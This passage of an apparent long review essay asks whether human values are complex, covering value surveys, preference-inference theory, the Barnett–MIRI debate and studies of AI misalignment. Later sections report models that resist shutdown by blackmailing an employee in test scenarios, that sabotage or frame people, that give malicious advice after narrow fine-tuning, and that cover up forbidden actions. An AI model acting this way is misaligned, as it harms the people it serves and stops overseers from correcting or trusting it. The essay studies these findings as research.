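Sripada replies that a scale in the brain needn't be as consistent as the one in economic theory. This seems right, since a kitchen scale that drifts with the temperature still measures flour and sugar in the same units. Inconsistent choices are therefore good evidence against a fixed scale, but much weaker evidence against any common scale. The brain scans have limits too, because a signal that follows whatever standard matters at the moment could look like a universal scale.

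Even if the common scale exists, it doesn't make the things people choose one kind of thing. A supermarket prices bread and soap in pounds, but nobody concludes that its customers want only pounds, or that soap would do for a sandwich. Suppose a person's choices follow the formula

V = 5 × food + 8 × safety + 3 × friendship.

V is a single number, but calculating it requires knowing all three goods, their weights and how to recognise each good. Defining "friendship" alone may take many pages. Sripada's own account begins with a list of different aims, each with a weight. The brain uses the single number to choose, and that number could summarise a very long list.

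Sripada defines value by its role in choosing and leaves open how it relates to pleasure, so a common scale doesn't support hedonism. Pluralists can use the scale to help explain how people weigh different goods, but it doesn't show that those weights are correct. If Walasek and Brown are right instead, a description of human values may have to be longer, because it must give separate weights for each standard and say when each one applies.

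### Lists of values

Psychologists have also tried to list values by asking people directly. The best-known list comes from the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz. In 1992 he published results from 20 countries, where people had rated 56 values, such as freedom, wealth and obedience, as guiding principles in their lives. He drew statistical maps that put two values close together if people who rated one highly tended to rate the other highly. The values formed a rough circle, which he divided into ten broader values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature.

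Schwartz and colleagues expanded the list from ten values to nineteen in 2012, after studying 6,059 people in ten countries. For example, they split self-direction into independence of thought and independence of action, and added humility and "face", the wish to protect one's public image. In 2022, Schwartz and Jan Cieciuch tested a revised questionnaire on 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups. The nineteen values appeared around the circle in the predicted order, though the questionnaire measured only fifteen of them reliably in the vast majority of groups.

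Schwartz regards the circle of values as continuous, like a colour wheel, so researchers can divide it into broader or narrower values depending on what they need. The change from ten values to nineteen is a finer division of the same circle, not a discovery that people have nearly twice as many values as he had thought.

In a 2017 study, Jennifer Talevich and colleagues collected 161 human motives from a century of psychological writing, had people judge how similar the motives were, and used a computer to group them into a tree with five levels. The broadest level has three groups: meaning, communion (roughly, closeness to other people) and agency (roughly, getting things done). These divide into nine narrower groups, including health, family, and morality and virtue. The number of motives in the study is therefore three, nine or 161, depending on the level at which they are counted.

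Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse studied moral rules rather than personal goals. Their theory is that morality consists of ways to solve problems of cooperation. In 2019 they searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for seven kinds of behaviour:

- helping relatives
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
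- respecting other people's property

The accounts recorded a moral judgement of one of these in 962 cases, and the judgement was favourable in 961. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of Pacific islands, where people admired open theft as a show of dominance. In 2024, Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry searched texts about 256 societies by computer and again found these morals in most of them.

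This is impressive evidence that people share some moral values, but it doesn't show that there are only seven. The researchers looked for behaviour that their theory predicted, so a rule about food or burial that had nothing to do with cooperation wouldn't have counted against the theory. Even if cooperation explains why every item is on the list, the items may have no simple content in common, just as hunger and love are different desires even though natural selection explains both.

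The three projects count different things, so their different totals don't contradict each other. Beauty appears on Frankena's list of goods and in Schwartz's questionnaire, but not among Curry's seven, which are all ways of cooperating. All three projects make it unlikely that people think they care about only one thing. In Schwartz's surveys, pleasure is one of many principles that people say guide their lives. A hedonist can reply that the others are means to pleasure, and the surveys can't rule this out, because a guiding principle may be an end or a means.

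### What the number of factors measures

Statistical maps like Schwartz's, and the related method of factor analysis, depend on differences between people, so a count of ten or nineteen values shouldn't be read as the length of a description of human values. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions, or factors, that explain why people who give one answer also tend to give another.

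Factors in survey data reflect differences between people's answers, so they miss values that everyone shares. Suppose a questionnaire asks how important it is not to spend one's life in agony, and everyone chooses the highest rating. Those ratings can't help predict answers to other questions, so they contribute nothing to the factors, but a description of human values that left this one out would be badly incomplete. Being conscious is another such value, and almost nobody would think to put it on a questionnaire.

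A small number of factors can also summarise a large number of values. Imagine that people care about a hundred things, but differ only in how much weight they give to the fifty that involve other people. A factor analysis would find one factor. That factor would be very useful for predicting how two people will disagree, while a full account of either person would still need all hundred values. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity,

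K(one person's values) ≤ K(what people share) + K(how this person differs) + c,

where c is a short program that combines the two descriptions. Factor counts concern the middle term on the right, and the shared part could be far longer.

Labels such as "benevolence" are also short only because human readers fill in the rest, as they do with "worthwhile happiness". The number of factors therefore can't refute the complexity thesis. It can't establish the thesis either, because the shared part could in principle be simple.

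### Separating what people want from how they err

Researchers can't infer people's values by watching what they do, instead of using questionnaires, without making further assumptions. Mindermann and Armstrong proved this in 2018 in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. In their model, a person has a reward function R, which scores how much she wants each possible action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all her reasoning, including her mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and has to work out both p and R.

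Suppose Ana always eats cake when she can choose between cake and salad. At least four explanations fit.

| Explanation | Score for cake | Score for salad | How Ana chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is perfectly rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher score |
| She is perfectly irrational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower score |
| She wants nothing | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the scores are |
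| She has a weakness for sugar | 0.5 | 1 | Triples the score of anything sugary, then takes the higher |

Most people who know Ana would probably choose the last explanation, but her behaviour doesn't support it over the others. Watching her in other situations doesn't help, because an observer can give whatever she does a score of 1 and every alternative 0, and conclude that she is perfectly rational. Asking her doesn't help either, because her answers are also behaviour, and a perfectly irrational Ana would give the wrong ones.

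Scientists often resolve such ambiguity by choosing the simplest explanation, a principle known as Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and show that the principle fails here. Any complete explanation must generate all of Ana's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. The first three explanations consist of only that description and a few lines of code, so they are about as short as an explanation can be.

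Simplicity also can't distinguish what Ana wants from its exact opposite. If −p is the planner that reverses every score before applying p, then

(−p)(−R) = p(R).

Reversing both a person's wants and her way of choosing leaves her behaviour unchanged and makes the explanation of it barely longer. The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, because someone could design a strange one in which the correct explanation is very short.

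Mindermann and Armstrong also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is longer than the first three. They cite an experiment in which how much people would pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers. The effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation has to include the size of this mistake for each product, and similar details for hundreds of other biases. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and a person may change her mind when someone argues with her.

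People often agree about what others want. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share "normative assumptions" about which desires are likely and what counts as a mistake. For example, an observer might assume that people rarely want to be ill. With enough of these assumptions, an observer can learn a lot from behaviour, but can't learn the assumptions from observation alone.

The theorem doesn't show that human values are complex. Most of the extra length in the sensible explanation could come from the planner, since the behavior of someone with one simple desire and many bad habits would also take a long time to explain. A hedonist and a pluralist could therefore agree about everything a person will ever do and still disagree about how many things she wants.

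## What language models show about human values

Language models seem to have learned many of the assumptions people share about which desires are likely and what counts as a mistake. A language model is a program that learns from an enormous amount of human writing to predict how a text continues. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Nobody writes a full list of human values into it, so its behaviour is some evidence about how hard those values are to learn and how they are connected.

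### A prediction about unfamiliar cases

Yudkowsky's contrast between facts and values in the Arbital article implies a prediction about language models. If value has many independent "gears" instead of a simple core, a model that learns to behave well in some cases may not behave well in very different ones.

Suppose a machine learns from thousands of examples that lying, stealing and breaking promises are wrong. If these acts are wrong only because they cause pain, the machine can learn that one reason and use it to judge any other act. But if people object to different acts for unrelated reasons, the machine can't work out from those examples whether it is wrong for a family to eat its dead dog.

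A commenter in a later debate pointed out another difference between facts and values. Reality corrects false beliefs about facts, but it may not correct mistakes about values. An engineer with a bad theory of bridges will eventually see one collapse, but a machine could misunderstand friendship and never observe anything that conflicts with its view.

Yudkowsky concluded that people should be suspicious of a machine that seems to be "pulling correct moral answers from nowhere". He thought such a machine was much more likely to have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it than to have found a simple core of morality.

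Language models' good moral answers have another plausible explanation. Their training text is full of people praising, blaming and apologising to each other, and a model could learn a long, untidy pattern from it. The model would then answer most new questions well, because few are unlike anything people have written about. Good answers to everyday moral questions are therefore weak evidence that morality has a simple core. Researchers could better test Yudkowsky's prediction by observing how models behave in strange situations and after training on one narrow kind of case.

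### Barnett's argument about specifying values

Matthew Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that language models' good answers to everyday questions undercut an older worry of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI had worried that people would find it very hard to specify what they value in a form that a machine could use.

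Barnett distinguishes specifying values from understanding them. A machine could understand what people value and still lie about it or keep quiet. To specify values, people need something they can consult to tell good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett thought GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, came close to this. People could describe an outcome and ask whether it was good, and he judged the answers to be nearly as reliable as an average person's. GPT-4 also usually did what its users meant, even when their literal words allowed something else.

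In his view, the complexity thesis shows only that machines have to learn human values because programmers can't write them out. That rules out some very naive methods, but it gives little indication of how hard the rest of the job is. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, and his main point wasn't that those values are simple.

MIRI's researchers replied that their worry had always been about what a machine pursues. Nate Soares said he remembered people arguing that of course an AI could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and work out what they mean by "value", and that the hard part was making it care.

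The older texts support both sides. In a 2017 talk, Soares called the scene in *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room a "pretty realistic" picture of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's instructions left out other things Mickey cared about. The broom pursued the goal it had, so this is a worry about specifying goals. But MIRI's research agenda from the same year also suggested that machines could learn values from examples, as they learn to recognise cats. It added that a machine able to work out the intended goal would still have to be deliberately designed to pursue it. MIRI seems to have thought, as Barnett says, that specifying the goal and making a machine pursue it were both hard, and it never thought that solving the first problem would solve the second.

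MIRI expected machines to become good at language later than they did. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If that were true, machines would learn to understand moral language too late for anyone to use that ability in setting their goals. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky didn't expect machines to handle language as well as GPT-4 does so early.

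Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand more than human-level moral judgement. That seems right for a model that gives advice, but the same model could still be a bad target for a powerful machine to maximise, because of the Goodhart effect. His evidence therefore bears more on whether machines can learn complex values than on whether those values are fragile.

### "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes"

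Much of the dispute concerns Yudkowsky's 2007 essay "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". In its main example, your mother is trapped in a burning building and you wish for her to get further from its centre. The wish comes true when something throws her out of the building. But you also wanted her to be alive, and would rather she were unburned than badly burned. Yudkowsky writes that a finite description could cover all the judgements you would make about such outcomes, but that this "does not make it small".

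In a note he later added to the essay, Yudkowsky denied that the story is about AI and said that its point is the algorithmic complexity of human values. One reviewer of Barnett's post called the denial implausible. Another said he would keep reading the essay as a parable about AI and genies, regardless of the note.

The note is right about the essay's central claim. The story shows how much the wish left unsaid, whether or not a cleverer genie could have guessed the rest. The passage doesn't imply that no machine could learn the unsaid part.

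The note is less convincing as a guide to how people used such stories. Yudkowsky was writing about the goals people could safely give a machine, and Soares later presented a very similar story as realistic. A year after his post, Barnett wrote that many people around 2015 expected an AI to pursue a subtly flawed goal to its logical extreme, whereas language models usually carry out instructions as their users intend. This is a fair criticism of the old picture as a description of current models, but it doesn't count against the complexity thesis, because a model that would bring the mother out unburned has learned many of the things the wish left out.

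### What a model's size reveals

One reader of Barnett's post thought that GPT-4 did have implications for complexity. He imagined someone learning in 2000 that a hundred-line program could specify human values perfectly. That person should conclude that human values aren't very complex. GPT-4 contains a rough version of such a program somewhere in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The part that represents values must be much smaller than the whole, because GPT-4 knows about so many other things. In terms of Kolmogorov complexity,

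K(the model's moral judgements) ≤ K(the model's weights) + c,

where c is the length of a short program that puts questions to the model.

The inequality is correct, but the limit it sets is very high. Another reader estimated that GPT-4 is about a thousand times the size of the human genome, which holds at most 775 megabytes. If one ten-thousandth of such a model represented values, that part would still be as large as the text of a hundred novels. The same reader pointed out that Yudkowsky's evolutionary argument already implies that human values take up less space than the genome, so supporters of that argument shouldn't be surprised that those values fit into GPT-4.

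A model much smaller than the genome would be a better test. If it judged moral cases as well as people do, its size would set a tighter upper limit on how complicated those judgements could be. For a ten-megabyte model, that limit would be about the length of thirteen novels, which is still far from a simple rule.

GPT-4 is evidence against some extreme views about the complexity of human values. Someone might have thought that the only way to describe human values was to simulate a whole society of people debating morality, and that the smallest error in the simulation would ruin the result. This is harder to believe now that GPT-4 gives sensible answers to moral questions without simulating anyone in such detail.

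### How bad advice about cars spreads

A surprising discovery in 2025 gave people a way to study how the parts of a model's good behaviour are connected. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model a little further, on a small set of 6,000 requests for computer code with answers that contained security flaws. Afterwards the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

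In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training on wrong answers in subjects other than coding can also cause misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight such subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They then asked each new model 44 questions, and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intention to harm or control people or encouraged illegal or unethical acts. A model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme when a user asked for quick ways to make money.

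Bad advice in every subject had a similar effect, and subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Correct answers in the same subjects didn't cause misalignment. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so safety training wearing off can't fully explain it.

Wang and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives a score for each one. A score carries far less information than a written example, but rewarding wrong answers still made models broadly misaligned. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it. The written reasoning of some of these models included references to playing a character, such as a "bad boy".

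They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features. From 2.1 million features, they picked the ten that had the most control over misalignment. They called the most powerful one a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples also reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

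### One connected thing, or one familiar character

Some people see emergent misalignment as a sign that models represent good conduct as a connected whole. If a model stored good conduct as many unrelated rules, training it to give bad advice about cars should change the rule about cars but not the rule about robbing banks. Emergent misalignment therefore looks like a problem for Yudkowsky's picture of many independent gears.

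But a small change can affect a very long description all at once. Turning a photograph into its negative takes one short instruction, however much detail the photograph contains. Similarly,

K(bad conduct) ≤ K(good conduct) + K(the change) + c,

where c is the length of a short program that applies the change. The experiments suggest that the change is short. They reveal very little about the length of the description of good conduct that it acts on.

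A model's values may also be connected by a type of character rather than by goodness itself. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examines four models with public weights. Fine-tuning that caused misalignment strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Strengthening a single feature in a well-behaved model made up to 62% of its answers misaligned. When Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the origin of the features that mattered, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

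That would explain why the faults appear together. A villain in a story is often cruel, dishonest and power-hungry, while a real mechanic who gives careless advice may be a devoted father who would never rob a bank. A model that has read many such stories could learn that bad traits go together, even if the things people value have no common source.

Other studies support the view that the character exists before the bad training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identifies the relevant structure in a model before it is misaligned, and compares its effects with those of random structures of the same size. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to partly predict how well it would do on particular questions afterward. They also found that the misalignment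 affected some questions much more than others, a pattern that a single switch between good and evil wouldn't produce by itself.

The effect may also be less stable than it first seemed. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), narrow training did cause misalignment, and a few good examples appeared to remove it almost immediately. But after the researchers adjusted the examples without changing their meaning, models could repeatedly become misaligned and recover. The researchers suspect that some of the reported behaviour comes from superficial properties of the training examples. They also found no stable internal sign of misalignment during training. These results are a good reason to doubt that 200 harmless examples will always repair a model. They are weaker evidence against the persona explanation, because strengthening or suppressing a feature tests its effect directly.

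### Teaching a model the reasons

Emergent misalignment shows that bad conduct can spread from one subject to many others. Yudkowsky's prediction was about good conduct, and the most detailed evidence on that comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop older Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model reads company emails showing that an employee is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair unless the employee cancelled the shutdown.

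Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, on average, in tests involving blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly tripling the amount of this training lowered it to about 1%.

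A very different set of examples worked just as well as that larger set, with only a twenty-eighth as much text. In these conversations, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The AI isn't in trouble and has nothing to gain by cheating. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's document about how Claude should behave.

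In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations.

| Training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour in the three tests |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 22% |
| Examples of resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| The same kind of examples, with ethical reasoning | about 3% |
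| Nearly three times as much of that training | about 1% |
| Advice to users with dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

Training a model on cases like the test had much the result Yudkowsky predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which didn't have that training. Training on advice about other people's dilemmas generalised better, which is less likely if Yudkowsky is right. Kutasov and colleagues think this is because the advice teaches the principles behind good behaviour. Those principles needn't be few or simple. The training may have made the model rely on a complex pattern it had already learned from human writing.

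The blackmail cases also support MIRI's side of the argument with Barnett. Before making its threat, one model wrote that using the affair as leverage "could be considered blackmail", but it went ahead because being shut down would prevent it from reaching its goal. It could recognise the moral problem, so failure in an unfamiliar situation doesn't always mean that a model has an incomplete description of human values.

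More recent experience at Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of its interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". He says attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also mentions that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

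The two accounts are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues tested a few kinds of scenario and say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in others. Good conduct sometimes seems to carry over to new situations, especially when the training includes reasons, but much less reliably than it should if the models had found a simple core of morality.

It is also becoming harder to check Yudkowsky's suspicion that a machine might only be saying what people want to hear. Lindsey reports that a recent model, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than earlier ones at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers who want to know why it behaved well may learn less from its explanations, so they increasingly need to examine its internal activity.

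### Whether human values are a natural category

Some people think that models learn human values fairly easily because those values are a "natural abstraction", a category that many different learners will form because it helps them make sense of the world. "Tree" is probably such a category. It helps people predict where they will find shade, fruit or firewood, and people with very different interests will draw its boundaries in roughly the same places.

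There is some evidence for this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reviews research that found nearly the same internal direction for misalignment in separately trained misaligned models. But models tend to learn from similar text, so a shared category could come from their training data. Agreement between learners with very different experiences would be much better evidence.

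Even a natural category can be complicated. One participant in the debate over Barnett's post noted that any advanced AI would probably learn human psychology, although it is very complex and a small mistake about it can ruin a prediction. Similarly, almost any system that reads enough English will learn its spelling, including the silent letters in "knight" and "debt", but a full description of English spelling still needs a long list of exceptions. Human values could likewise be easy to learn from examples but hard to summarise.

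The same participant thought a machine was more likely to form a natural category for doing what people mean than for human values themselves. Doing what people mean would have a much shorter description, and it is one of the indirect solutions that the complexity thesis does not cover.

A model that learns from human writing mostly learns how people already judge things, which may differ from what they would endorse after reflection. A model trained only on European books from 1700 might accurately describe how readers of the time viewed slavery, but most people today would reject many of those views. Further training can push a model towards better judgements, but then its developers have to decide which judgements are better.

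Some researchers think current models would compare well with people even after reflection. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025), imagined choosing between what Claude 3 Opus and a typical human would each want after ideal reflection. He called it "a pretty close call" and said he would probably pick Claude, though he remains very worried about future models. He also had to guess what each would want, since nobody has carried out ideal reflection for a person or a machine.

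## Moral realism and the hope of a simple morality

A machine that learns from human writing picks up people's moral mistakes along with their values. If moral realism is right, some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes, and a person or a machine might do better by working out those truths directly. Some people who hope for this also expect moral truth to be simple.

### Why realism seems to go with simplicity

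In 2010, in the discussion of Dai's *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, the philosopher Toby Ord explained why moral realism fits well with simple values and anti-realism with complex ones. If values depend on what human beings are like, they can be complex because human beings are, and a long list of them needs no special explanation. But if value is a fundamental part of reality, Occam's razor counts against a long list, just as it would count against a physical theory with forty basic forces.

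The search for simple moral theories may depend on realism. Many philosophers want a moral theory to be simple and to explain a lot, as well as to fit people's intuitions. Zhao argues in *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?* that the most natural justification for this preference presupposes realism in a broad sense, and that anti-realists may have no justification for it at all. A physicist who prefers the simpler of two theories hopes it is more likely to be true. If there is no independent moral truth to find, someone who simplifies her values may only be giving up things she cares about.

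Still, many realists have been pluralists. Ross was one, and so was the British philosopher G. E. Moore, who thought goodness was a simple property that many different things had, above all friendship and the enjoyment of beauty. The writer C. S. Lewis believed that cultures around the world had recognised an objective moral law. As Carlsmith explains, Lewis sometimes seemed to give absolute authority to the whole of traditional morality, a large body of duties. Anti-realists can also have simple values, since someone may want only pleasure and regard this as just her own preference.

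Occam's razor also gives realists less reason to expect simplicity than it seems to. A simple theory still has to fit the evidence, and for a moral theory much of that evidence is people's judgements about cases. A realist who trusts the common judgement about the experience machine needs a theory that fits it. Ross ended up with four goods by fitting his theory to judgements of this kind. A realist who thinks there is only one good needs a reason to distrust most of them.

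### Leaving morality for the machine to discover

The LessWrong wiki blames "bad metaethics" for some people's failure to appreciate how complex values are. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. The wiki describes someone who hears about the paperclip maximiser and objects that no really intelligent being would choose such a stupid goal. He ranks paperclips very low himself and expects every sufficiently clever mind to agree.

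If he were right, nobody would need to describe what is good, because the machine would find out for itself. Someone who believes this has no reason to try writing a description, and so never discovers how long it would be. Even a realist who doesn't think morality is simple could miss how complex value is in this way. He might accept that the full truth would fill a library and expect the machine to discover all of it.

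In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky (2008) describes two mistakes. The first is to believe that programmers need to give a machine only one great moral principle. The second, which he considers worse, is to believe that they needn't give it even that, because any AI would reach the principle anyway. He also mentions a milder version of the second mistake, which he says he held in 1996, in which people keep their own flawed instructions out of the machine and hope that it will arrive at a virtue they couldn't have taught it.

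Universal agreement would have a surprising consequence for complexity. Suppose every sufficiently intelligent mind would reach the same moral view, whatever it started out wanting and whatever it had experienced. Then

K(what is good) ≤ K(one such mind) + c,

where c is the length of a short program that runs the mind and asks for its conclusions. If a short program can produce a very intelligent mind, morality has a short description in the mathematical sense, even if its full contents would take years to read. The digits of pi are similar, since a few lines of code can print as many of them as anyone wants. This is a better reason to expect simplicity than Occam's razor, but it depends on the agreement being universal.

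### Why an intelligent machine might not care

Yudkowsky argues that no argument could persuade every possible mind. A mind is a physical system, and for any system that accepts an argument, someone could build a nearly identical one that rejects it. He imagines a machine in which a transistor outputs +3 volts when the machine accepts an argument. Its builders have added a little grey man, who climbs out of a trapdoor at that moment and changes the output to −3 volts, however good the argument is.

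This doesn't refute moral realism, although people have cited it as if it did. *No Universally Compelling Arguments in Math or Science* points out that the same reasoning applies to those subjects. In one of Yudkowsky's own examples, four red balls and one white ball are drawn from a barrel. A mind that follows a standard rule gives a probability of 5/7 that the next ball will be red. Another mind with odd starting assumptions can follow the laws of probability just as correctly and arrive at 2/7. Their disagreement doesn't imply that there is no fact about what is in the barrel.

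However, the comparison with science reveals a problem for the hope that machines will discover morality. Mistakes about facts make it harder for a mind to achieve its goals, as a bad theory of bridges does for an engineer, so capable minds will tend to agree about facts. But a paperclip maximiser that sees nothing wrong with cruelty may make just as many paperclips as one that believes cruelty is wrong. Anyone who expects intelligent machines to be good has to explain why moral mistakes would make them less capable.

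The orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, implies that there is no such explanation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who named and defended the thesis, notes in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that it draws support from David Hume. Hume thought that beliefs never lead anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, a machine could learn every moral truth and still not want to act on any of them.

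The thesis doesn't need Hume's theory, however. Even if some moral beliefs do motivate people by themselves, a machine could have a desire that outweighs them. It could also be extremely intelligent without forming those beliefs, because Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache next Wednesday. That may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at making plans. A realist can likewise call the paperclip maximiser irrational, but that wouldn't give it any reason to stop.

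Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that anyone who denies the orthogonality thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient machine could ever pursue. If that goal were making paperclips, a society would have to fail to build an efficient paperclip-making machine even with a million years, vast resources and every incentive to succeed. No system of rewards could train such a machine. A human society determined to make paperclips would also have to fail, which conflicts with what we know about people.

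Armstrong excludes a few goals. A machine whose goal is to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long, and a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down would cripple any machine that had it. These exceptions don't help the realist, because they don't rule out an intelligent machine whose goal is to make paperclips.

These arguments make a convincing case that an intelligent machine with terrible goals is possible. They don't show how likely it is, and Armstrong says his arguments can't prove the thesis for the machines that people could actually build. Most of those machines may turn out decent because people train them on human writing and reward them for behaving well. But then their decency would come from training rather than intelligence, and it wouldn't be evidence that morality is simple.

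### Moral truths that don't move everyone

A participant in the 2010 discussion, writing as Roko, named the ambitious hope "strong moral realism", the claim that almost all beings with enough computing power and scientific knowledge would agree on how the universe ought to be and would help make it that way. He complained that philosophers who call themselves realists mean something much weaker. On their view, it may be a fact that everyone ought to respect human rights, but a paperclip maximiser could accept that fact and keep making paperclips.

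Ord replied that strong moral realism is a prediction about aliens and machines, not a philosophical claim. He added that clever beings might refuse to believe true claims about mathematics too. He thought the prediction was false, although he wouldn't be surprised if very different beings agreed to a considerable extent.

Ord replies by separating three claims that people often conflate: that moral truths exist, that every intelligent being would discover them, and that every being that discovered them would act on them. A moral realist has to accept only the first.

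Sterelny and Fraser defend a realism of this modest kind in *Evolution and Moral Realism* (2017). They argue that moral facts are facts about cooperation. Our ancestors depended on finding good partners and being chosen as partners, and the most reliable way to seem trustworthy was often to be trustworthy. Evolution and culture therefore made people sensitive to what keeps cooperation going. On this view, a moral rule is true if it belongs to a nearly ideal set of rules, one that would bring people large and suitably shared gains from cooperation if they adopted it. "Do not be cruel" probably belongs to most such sets. The view is realist because a rule can belong to such a set even if everybody rejects it.

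Sterelny and Fraser compare everyday morality with ancient astronomy. People long ago were badly wrong about what the stars were, but many of their beliefs about the sky were true and helped them act successfully. Beliefs about witches gave no such help, since burning accused witches did not protect harvests. Sterelny and Fraser think that some moral rules reflect real facts about cooperation, while others survive because they mark who belongs to a group or because they suit powerful people.

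This is a plausible defence of moral truth, but it offers little hope of a machine that becomes good by itself. Sterelny and Fraser say that moral facts motivate people because of human evolution and upbringing, not because of anything in the facts themselves. A machine with no need for partners could know all about cooperation and use that knowledge only to predict what people will do.

Their theory doesn't make morality simple either. The best rules depend on a group's size, how varied its members are and how they live, and there may be a trade-off between the total gains from cooperation and how fairly people share them. One sentence can state what makes a rule true, but a list of the true rules could be very long. People also value things that have little to do with cooperation, such as listening to music alone. Other realists who identify moral facts with natural ones do propose a single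 value. For the American writer Sam Harris, it is the wellbeing of conscious creatures.

### Petersen's argument from complex goals

The philosopher Steve Petersen's more hopeful argument, in *Superintelligence as superethical* (2016), unusually starts from complexity. He points out that even telling a machine to "maximise paperclips" leaves a great deal open, such as whether staples count, and whether a paperclip still counts if it is 20 nanometres long or if no paper is left for it to hold. Programmers couldn't settle all such questions beforehand, so the machine would have to learn what its final goal is.

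To learn its final goal, a machine needs a standard for telling right answers from wrong ones. That standard can't be a further goal, because the further goal would then be the final one. Petersen proposes coherence as the standard. The machine would look for the version of its goal that fits best with its other beliefs and goals, much as a person does when working out what she really wants from life.

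Petersen then argues that coherence leads towards ethics. An agent's plans have to fit with those of its future selves. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, who imagines a woman called Hortense with the indifference to future Tuesdays that Parfit described. To save a little money, Hortense books a painful operation for next Tuesday without enough anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she'll be horrified and want to cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there against her future self's will.

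A machine that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp boundary between its future self and a descendant. Petersen thinks it would also see no sharp boundary between its own goals and those of its designers. A machine built to make paperclips would notice that its designers wanted them to hold paper together. The designers' goals are connected to other people's, so the machine would end up looking for a goal that fits with everyone's. Petersen considers this search very close to ethical reasoning.

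The argument is weakest where it moves from understanding the designers' goals to sharing them. A machine could study the designers to find out what they meant by "paperclip" without caring whether they survive. Even a machine that considers everyone's goals needs some way to settle conflicts between them, and more than one way may be coherent. Petersen himself mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that somebody could be perfectly coherent and still want as much suffering as possible.

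Petersen puts the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30%, and he makes an exception for simple goals. If programmers could specify a paperclip exactly, down to its alloy and shape, the machine would have nothing to learn and so no reason to think about anyone else. His argument doesn't support the hope of a simple morality, since if it works, a machine becomes ethical because its goal is too complicated for anyone to write down.

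### What philosophers believe about realism

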